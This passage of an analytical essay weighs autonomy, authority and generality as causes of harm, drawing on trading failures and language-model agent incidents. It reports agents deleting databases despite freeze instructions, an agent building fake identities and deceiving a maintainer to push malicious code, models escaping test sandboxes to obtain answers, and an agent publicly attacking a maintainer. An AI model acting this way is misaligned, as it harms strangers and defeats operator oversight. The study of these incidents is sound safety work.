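At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, on a day when investors were already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had once sold as many contracts over more than five hours, using manual trading and programs that took price and time into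 account.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Such trading raises volume without adding lasting buyers. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the fund's program responded to rising volume by selling more.

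Meanwhile, standing offers to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000 by 2:45 p.m., according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC adviser's account of the investigation. The price dropped 5% in roughly five minutes.

Arbitrageurs then spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares pulled out, because prices had hit their risk limits or looked like data errors. Shares in Procter & Gamble fell 36% within minutes. Berman points out that nobody in the market had put up just $25 million to buy them when they were down 23%. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08, most prices had recovered.

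The crash briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, but that figure isn't comparable with Knight's $460 million loss, because investors who held on to their shares got nearly all of that value back within half an hour. The lasting losses, which were gains for other traders, fell on people who sold at the bottom, including small investors whose stop-loss orders sold their shares automatically when prices fell.

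Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before to examine the role of high-frequency traders. As a group, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their pattern of trading didn't change significantly as prices fell. They may still have contributed to the fall, because shortly before prices hit bottom they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts while the market fell further. They also tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell, a pattern consistent with exploiting slower traders' outdated quotes.

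Berman reaches a similar conclusion about shares, where 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume. He rejects both the claim that these firms caused the crash and the claim that they steadied the market. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) also concludes that there was no single culprit.

How much the fund was to blame is disputed. It sold more than half of its contracts after the E-mini had started to recover. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders that would trade immediately against existing bids, but Menkveld and Yueshen (2016) found that about half of its orders were market orders, which do trade that way. If the official account is right, narrow programs did most of the damage through their effects on one another, as Perrow's theory of tightly coupled systems would predict.

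### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London broker made a large loss even though a person approved the order in advance. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order minute by minute.

A trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. A data feed had also failed, and the system filled in a price of −1, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right.

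The system asked the trader to confirm twice. The first pop-up contained 711 warnings but displayed only 18 without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that the system allowed. The second gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Automatic controls stopped most of the order:

| Stage | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the trader couldn't override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
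| The trader's confirmations | None | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the execution system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | Nearly all the rest | $1.4 billion already sold |

The execution program was designed to spread its sales over the day, which left time to catch the mistake. At 9:07, 11 minutes after sending the order, the trader noticed an odd position and investigated. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10. Staff covering for the usual monitoring team had failed to escalate 284 alerts, and another team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%.

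That loss was about a tenth of Knight's, but human approval doesn't explain the difference, since the same person made the mistake and approved it. Hard limits and slow execution did far more than approval to contain the loss. The trader helped more by watching the results than by approving the order. The case also involved some autonomy, because the trader approved one enormous order and a program then chose the individual trades.

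### What made the losses large

| | Knight | Flash Crash | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | None for the child orders | A fund chose the sale and the program | A trader confirmed the order twice |
| Time before it stopped | About 45 minutes | 13 minutes, until a trading halt | 14 minutes |
| Amount traded by then | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | $1.9 billion sold by the fund's program | $1.4 billion sold |
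| Loss | $460 million | Unknown; $1 trillion fall in value, mostly temporary | $48 million |

For a program that repeats an error, a rough estimate of the loss is

loss = the smaller of r × T and C

where r is the rate at which it loses money, T is the time until something stops it, and C is the most it can lose in total before it runs into a limit. Speed raises r, and authority over capital sets C. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so stopping SMARS after five minutes would have cut the loss to about $50 million at the same rate.

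An enforced limit would have helped far more. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit would have blocked further orders almost at once. Losing the same 7% of that position would then have cost Knight about $140,000. These estimates assume the positions grew at a constant rate, although the botched repair probably made them grow faster.

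Knight's size also made each mistake more expensive. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. A small investor using a program with the same bug would have run out of money long before moving prices that much.

Links between programs spread the harm to people who had no part in the original order. Other investors received worse prices because of Knight's trades, although some received better ones. In the Flash Crash, the links turned a sale in one futures market into a collapse in the prices of hundreds of shares.

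These cases show that a narrow system can do severe financial harm. Every program involved was narrow, so the cases can't establish whether a more general system with the same speed and capital would do worse. They also don't provide an incident rate.

### Frequent small crashes and rare large losses

Very fast price moves are common. They usually end before anyone can react, and most do little harm. Nanex defines a mini flash crash as an uninterrupted move of at least 0.8% in a single stock within 1.5 seconds. *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* cites a study by Johnson and colleagues that found 18,520 such crashes between 2006 and 2011.

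*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) found that mini flash crashes reduce the number of shares on offer and widen the gap between buying and selling prices. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that fewer than 40% of the crashes in data from 2007 and 2008 recovered completely within the next 100 trades.

A person, as well as an autonomous program, can start an event too fast for people to stop. Braun and colleagues found that a single market order, which a person can place, caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of cases. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) conclude in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* that the main cause is a brief shortage of standing orders, whoever is trading.

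Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but that increase doesn't measure the effect of automation. Of the 2021 events, 492 occurred on one day in January, nearly all in American Airlines shares, during a short squeeze, in which traders who had bet against a stock rushed to buy it back. Without that day, the 2021 count would still be over 80% higher than in 2014, but the two samples contain somewhat different stocks.

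The number of incidents is a poor guide to total harm if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few huge losses make up much of the total. Suppose every loss is at least $1 million and the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is x^−1.2. More than half of losses would be under $2 million, but the average would be $6 million, and the largest 1% of losses would account for about 46% of the total. A firm that had suffered ten losses would have a 90% chance of never having had one in the top 1%, so it would probably underestimate the risk if it relied on its own record.

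The exponent in that example is invented, but both firms had a much smaller loss before the famous one. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk accidentally kept using test data after a disaster drill, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Its loss ten months later was about 60 times as large. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reports that Citigroup lost $2.7 million on a mishandled share order in 2018 and 18 times as much in 2022. Four losses that regulators chose to describe can't establish the true distribution, but they show that each firm's earlier loss would have been a misleading guide to its risk.

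Capping losses is especially valuable when their distribution is heavy-tailed. In the invented example, capping each loss at $10 million would affect only about 6% of incidents but cut the average loss from $6 million to about $2.8 million.

### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

Pre-trade limits apply to each order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would put a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also block orders that look like duplicates or have a clearly wrong price or size. The firm's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

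The SEC's market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year when SMARS, the firm's order router, failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. A legal duty to have limits evidently achieves little if the firm's limits can't block an order.

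Citigroup's order is better evidence that hard limits work, because they stopped $248 billion of what the trader was trying to send. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket of shares would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, but the firm didn't add one in London until 11 days after the incident. The London limit was $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell. Limits have to leave room for ordinary large trades, so a limit that catches gross errors still lets many smaller ones through.

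A kill switch cancels a program's outstanding orders and prevents it from sending more. A person can trigger it, or it can trigger automatically when losses pass a set level. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group but not for SMARS. A kill switch reduces T in the formula but doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then. Knight's 45-minute failure to stop SMARS suggests how much a quick shutdown could save, but this one case doesn't show how reliably kill switches work at firms that have them.

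Trading halts apply to everyone in a market. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically halted E-mini trading at 2:45:28 p.m. because further trades threatened to move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new opening price by auction, and the E-mini began to recover.

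The timing strongly suggests that the halt helped, although nobody can know how far the price would have fallen without it. The halt didn't protect the linked markets, since many individual shares reached their lowest prices after the E-mini resumed trading.

Within weeks, US exchanges proposed a similar control for individual shares. The SEC told Congress that if an S&P 500 stock moved more than 10% in five minutes, trading in it would stop everywhere for five minutes. Berman reported that the halts had stopped trading in about a dozen stocks within a few months, and he called the pilot successful. He didn't compare those stocks with similar ones that kept trading, so this is weak evidence that the halts reduced losses. The 10% trigger is also far too high to catch most mini flash crashes.

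Berman's investigation suggests that trading halts need coordination. Many firms had their own automatic pauses in May 2010, but these took effect at different times, so buyers dropped out while sellers were still active. Each pause protected the firm that used it but made prices worse for everyone still trading.

All these controls act on speed or authority. A $4 billion limit blocks any larger order, whether it comes from a person, a simple router or a general-purpose agent, and applying it doesn't require knowing how many other tasks the sender can perform. Some thresholds in AI law, by contrast, depend on the model.

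### Trading agents built on language models

Language-model agents could make trading systems more general, but one reported loss from 2026 is weak evidence of how they perform. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. "AI trading bot" can mean a language-model agent or a much simpler program, and a single case doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Finder warns that users are responsible for them.

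Unlike the errors at Knight and Citigroup, the tip was a payment rather than a trade, so a limit on share orders wouldn't necessarily have blocked it. SMARS could not have sent a tip, because it could only route orders. An agent that can also make payments needs a limit on those too, and each other kind of transaction it can make adds another way to lose money.

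## Failures of language-model agents

The same general language model can run as a chatbot or as an agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case in which Buck Shlegeris used a program that let Claude run commands. He asked the agent to connect to another computer on his network, then walked away. The agent went on to modify that computer's system and left the computer unusable. In a chat window, Claude could only have suggested those commands, and Shlegeris would have had to run each one himself.

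The two uses differ in autonomy and authority but are roughly equal in generality, though tools also widen the range of tasks a product can complete. Autonomy and authority tend to increase together, since people who give an agent tools usually let it use some of them without asking. If only the agent version of a model does harm, either autonomy or authority could be responsible.

### Four reported deletions

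In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a production (live) database during a "code and action freeze", which Digitalis describes as an explicit instruction to make no further changes without permission. The agent still had the technical means to delete the database, so the freeze depended on the model following that instruction.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) relies on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the database. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent's rules prohibited destructive or irreversible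 actions without explicit permission, but no technical barrier enforced them.

The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, during which rental companies lost access to customer records and bookings. Crane said that reservations from the previous three months were gone, but PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

The third case comes from a single Reddit post that its writer has since deleted. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. If so, the agent had permission to delete files across the project and deleted about 468 a second. Even someone watching closely would have lost thousands of files before reacting. A limit of 100 deletions would have paused the agent after about a fifth of a second.

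It isn't clear that an agent caused the fourth loss. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the final cut of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* had disappeared weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said this happened after the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its server. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the broadcaster's programme director denied that an agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". She said the main problem was a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but the broadcaster postponed it to the following year.

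These accounts come from people with something at stake. A founder or developer may prefer to blame the tool rather than their own choice of permissions, and a broadcaster may want to protect a production company it works with. The cases are still useful for examining how such losses could happen, even if some details are wrong.

### Could a narrow script have done the same damage?

A short script with the same permissions could have deleted the data in all four cases:

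| Case | How a narrow script could have caused the loss |
|---|---|
| Replit | A scheduled maintenance job runs during the freeze because nobody has switched it off |
| PocketOS | A repair script includes a command that deletes and recreates the storage volume |
| 48,218 files | A clean-up script starts in the wrong folder |
| Swedish season | A script that frees disk space treats the final cut as old data |

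The maximum loss therefore depended on authority and backups. Generality matters more to the likelihood of the loss than to its maximum size. The PocketOS script is the least plausible of the four, because a programmer fixing a credential would have little reason to write a command that deletes a database. The agent chose that command itself while working on a different problem.

A narrow script normally uses only the permissions its author had in mind. Suppose a login allows 50 operations, three of which can destroy data, and a script uses five harmless ones. As long as the script works as written, it never uses the three dangerous operations. A general agent with the same login could use any of the 50 that seemed to help with the task. Excess permissions are therefore more dangerous for a general agent, even though the worst possible loss is the same for both.

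The difference isn't absolute, since Knight Capital's router also ran code that nobody meant to use. People also delete data with faulty scripts, and errors such as a mistyped folder name rarely make the news. Without counts of both kinds of failure and of how often people use each tool, these cases can't show that agents lose data more often than scripts do.

Stories about agent failures would probably have grown in number even if agents had become no more dangerous, because people use agents more. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

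### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a more elaborate failure during its own testing in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

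In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the submission publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

No one was approving the agents' actions, and AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the runs. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A maintainer had refused the malicious code. AISI found no harm from the activity, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

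AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs the prompt wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond the intended scope to solve it. The agents also had no specific instruction against using the internet in this way. The faulty prompt can't be the full explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

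### What breadth of skill added

A narrow attack program with the same internet access could also have harmed strangers. A computer worm, for example, spreads by exploiting a known flaw in other people's software, but it can't infect systems without that flaw. Mythos 5 could switch methods. It combined programming with research on individuals and persuasive writing, and it maintained several false identities. It also planted hidden instructions for other AI systems, and one agent left messages on GitHub that later agents found and used.

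Breadth also made the limits on the agent's authority less secure. Mythos 5 could not change the open-source project without a maintainer's approval, and it tried to get that approval by deception. Persuasion does not work on a limit that software enforces, such as a spending cap, but an agent that writes well and can invent supporters might persuade a person to grant it authority that its operator never gave it.

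Something similar has happened outside a test. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The agent needed very little authority for this, because anyone can publish a web page. A narrow coding tool with permission to publish could not have written the attack.

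### How rare were these failures?

AISI's test was one of several similar incidents that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test. Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model breached another company during a cybersecurity test. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers.

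Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a rare figure for exposure. It covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 cybersecurity-test transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the incidents. It later found the fourth, widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and found no others of similar severity.

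Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,600 times lower, mainly because the larger set includes much activity in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible. The first rate is the better guide to cybersecurity tests with possible internet access. Neither rate measures the risk in ordinary use, because the models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

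### What agents do in ordinary use

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, described earlier, gives a broader picture of everyday use. The 998,481 actions that Claude scored were tool calls (single steps such as running a command or sending a message) from customers who build products on Claude. The researchers averaged the 1-to-10 scores over groups of similar actions, including these:

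| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy. Firms may withhold autonomy where the stakes are high, but high-risk work may also be rare at any level of autonomy, since the vast majority of actions were low-risk. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

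Averages can also hide a dangerous action in a group of mostly routine ones. If 999 routine fixes scored 3 for risk and one that wiped a database scored 10, the group's average would be 3.007. The PocketOS deletion began with a routine task, so people would probably not have foreseen it from a table of averages.

Claude judged 0.8% of the actions in the sample, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Irreversibility is hard to judge from a single tool call because it often depends on backups. The PocketOS agent later described its deletion of the company's data as irreversible, but the company got the data back. In the Swedish case, a working backup would have made the deletion reversible.

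About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The 73% is an upper bound because, when the researchers checked Claude's labels, they found that it sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was involved, but rarely made the opposite mistake. At least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000, therefore seem to have involved nobody at the time, although some customers may have reviewed the results later.

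If irreversible actions were as likely as others to lack human supervision, the sample would include about 2,200 unsupervised irreversible actions. The true number could be much lower if firms supervise such actions more closely.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Similarly, long-standing Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted more.

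The extra interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users prevent more harm. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

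Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period. This is evidence that less intervention can accompany better work, but a completed task may still have harmful side effects.

The study's main weakness is that privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the model's scores against the underlying data. The autonomy score measures how independently an agent seems to operate, not whether anyone could stop it. An agent that follows explicit instructions would score low even if nobody approved its individual actions. The study contains no incident rate, so it can't test whether autonomy makes errors more common.

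Its sample also overrepresents long jobs because it is drawn from individual tool calls. A coding task with 500 calls is 500 times as likely to supply any given call as a refund that takes one call. This may partly explain why software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. The data come from one company and end in early 2026.

### Experiments that change the model

AISI's test doubled as a comparison of models in similar conditions, although its purpose was to compare two simulated networks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. The other runs can be worked out from AISI's totals:

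| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind. Both are general models that had internet access and didn't need approval for each step, so neither autonomy nor a large difference in generality convincingly explains the gap.

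*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports what AISI's researchers found in simulated replays of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models. Asking a model whether an action is harmful is therefore an unreliable way to predict what it will do.

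Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. In the second case, their better results would be weak evidence of how they behave in real work.

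In a more tightly controlled comparison, *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) tested three variants of one model, Mistral-Large, on the same ten scenarios, each giving an agent the chance to authorise a harmful act. The researchers ran each variant 240 times per scenario, for 2,400 runs per variant, and a second model judged the results. The variants authorised the act in 63%, 78% and 83% of runs.

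The scenario affected the rate of harmful authorisations more than the variant did. Averaged over the three variants, the rate ranged from 46% in a scenario about consumer data terms to 95% in one about a drug launch. Rates this high show that the scenarios were good at provoking failures, so they can't be read as rates for everyday use. Since all three variants come from one model, they are probably similarly general, and the 20-point gap between them is better evidence about the effects of training than about generality.

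### Experiments that change the setup

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measured how often the same models complied with harmful requests when run alone and inside harnesses designed for scientific work. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and passes results back to it. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests when it ran alone, 20% in the ChemToolAgent harness and 24% in Biomni. In a third harness, STELLA, none of the four models tested complied more often than it did alone.

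The gap was wider when the researchers used PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model gives in:

| Model under the PAIR attack | Alone | In a harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28% to 66% |

A model's safety record can therefore be a poor guide to the agent a firm builds on it. The underlying model was equally general in every condition, so its generality can't explain the increase. Autonomy alone doesn't explain it either, because STELLA turned the same models into agents without making them more compliant with direct requests. Each harness changed the tools, the instructions and the way the model worked through a task at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It also measured willingness to help with misuse, which may have different causes from accidental deletions.

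Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, described earlier, came closer to isolating the effect of the approval step, but it does not show how the agent's access affects the damage.

A fuller experiment would give one model the same tasks with broad and with narrow permissions, each with and without an approval step. Running a second, narrower system through the same conditions would also test the effect of generality. Both systems would have to be able to do the tasks, or a difference in skill would distort the comparison.

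The rarer the failures, the more runs such an experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that approval cuts harmful runs from 20% to 10%, researchers would need about 200 runs with approval and 200 without. For the same chance of detecting a cut from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, they would need about 47,000 of each. Researchers therefore have good reason to use scenarios that provoke failures, even though the results are harder to apply to ordinary work.

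### Which logs would separate the causes

Investigators could learn more from each real failure if they had the right records. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups, and one incident can involve all three. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, including its standing instructions and its harness. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear request, a malicious web page or more tool access than the job needs. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding information, choosing a bad plan or carrying out a good one badly.

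Applied to the PocketOS deletion, the framework suggests which records would test each explanation:

| Possible cause | Type | Records that would help test it |
|---|---|---|
| The harness should have blocked deletions but failed | System | Harness logs, system documentation and change logs |
| The login allowed far more than the task required | Contextual | The user's request, the tool's permitted actions and how the agent got access |
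| The agent misjudged what the deletion would affect | Cognitive | The model's written reasoning, its actions and their timestamps |

The explanation that the PocketOS agent wrote afterwards is a poor substitute for these records, because a model can plausibly explain its mistake without having access to the cause. Even reasoning recorded at the time can mislead. Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

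In the Swedish case, simpler records might settle the dispute. A server log that linked each deletion to an account and a time could show whether the commands came from an agent's login or a person's. If both used the same login, investigators would also need the agent's own record of its actions.

Without internal logs, even a well-documented flaw can have several explanations. Researchers found that a malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the model may have failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better detection would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

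The framework's list of recommended records has no separate entry for human approval. To study autonomy, investigators would also need to know which actions required approval, who gave it, what that person saw and how long they took. If a log records only "approved", investigators can't tell whether the person read the command before approving it.

Records may also be deleted before anyone looks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage. TechTarget reports that one of the break-ins by Claude models went unnoticed for months. If a break-in by a customer's agent went unnoticed for as long, the default records could be gone by the time anyone investigated. Keeping logs for longer costs money and puts private data at risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention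 for agents with access to things like bank accounts.

With the exact model version, settings and tool state, investigators can replay an incident and change one thing at a time. They could rerun the PocketOS task with a login that can't delete storage volumes, then with an approval step, then with a different model. If the agent tried to delete the database in every version but succeeded only with the original login, the login's permissions would explain the loss but not the attempt. Investigators would have to repeat each version many times, because an agent can respond differently to the same task. A model may also behave differently in a replay if it detects that it is being tested.

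## From recorded incidents to catastrophic harm

Deleted databases, car crashes and trading losses happen often enough for us to count them, but catastrophes don't. A property that predicts ordinary incidents well could therefore still be a poor guide to the worst ones.

Recorded incidents are far smaller in scale than catastrophic harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, though legal definitions differ. Knight Capital's $460 million loss would count as "severe" on that scale, one level below catastrophic, but even the smallest catastrophic loss would be more than 200 times as large.

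### What a record without catastrophes can rule out

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, and what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of N years passing without one is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest p that such a record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the yearly chance:

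| Years without a catastrophe | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 30%. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, since we would also expect ten years without a catastrophe if the yearly chance were one in a million.

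The calculation assumes that p stays the same, but AI systems change quickly. If only the last two years of use resemble today's, N is 2 and the exact bound is 78%.

Counting agent runs instead of years doesn't help. Suppose agents complete a billion runs a year for ten years without a catastrophe. The bound is then 3 in 10 billion per run, which at a billion runs a year still allows 0.3 catastrophes a year. If use grows tenfold, the same bound per run allows three a year.

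A record with no catastrophes also can't show whether catastrophic risk depends more on autonomy or on generality. If supervised systems have run for 100 million hours and unsupervised ones for 10 million, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is ten times as high for the unsupervised systems, but only because people have used them less.

### Why a few extreme events can outweigh thousands of small ones

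Suppose AI causes 10,000 small incidents a year that cost $100,000 each, or $1 billion in total. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The disaster adds $10 billion a year to the expected harm, ten times as much as the small incidents, but there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in a given decade. Anyone who compared autonomy with generality using the record of a decade without the disaster would be studying the causes of about 9% of the expected harm.

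One way to estimate the chance of rare disasters is to fit a curve to smaller losses and extend it, but when losses are heavy-tailed, as trading losses may be, the estimate depends heavily on the curve's exponent. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is x^−a, and an analyst estimates from 20 losses that a is 1.2. The 95% confidence interval for a would run from roughly 0.7 to 1.7, so the chance that a given loss exceeds $100 billion would be anywhere between about one in 3,000 and one in 300 million.

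Extending the curve also assumes that large losses have the same causes as small ones. That is plausible for trading errors, which can grow with the size of the position, but the number of deleted databases is much less likely to help estimate the chance of an engineered pandemic.

Near misses may be more informative, because investigators can estimate separately how often each safeguard fails. Suppose ten dangerous events a year reach two final safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. A disaster then happens about once in ten years if the safeguards fail independently, but about once a year if they always fail together. In the AI Security Institute's test, a maintainer's refusal kept malicious code out of a real project. A second maintainer would have added little protection if the same deception would have worked on both.

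### The case for generality

Generality could make catastrophic misuse more likely because a large attack usually requires several different skills. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 10% chance of managing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. A narrow tool that made one step certain would raise that to 1 in 10,000. A general assistant that raised the chance of every step to 30% would raise it to about 1 in 400, which is about 24 times the chance with the narrow tool.

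Saeri and colleagues add that a single system can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development.

A general model may also be skilled in areas nobody has tested, so its developer might not know that it needs a safeguard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

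However, breadth helps experts less than novices. A biologist who can already do four of the five steps may gain more from a narrow program that excels at the fifth than from a general one. A specialised tool for designing biological agents could also make the worst possible attack more severe, even if it could do nothing else. Generality may therefore mainly increase how many people could attempt an attack, while skill in one dangerous field determines how severe the attack could be.

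### The case for autonomy

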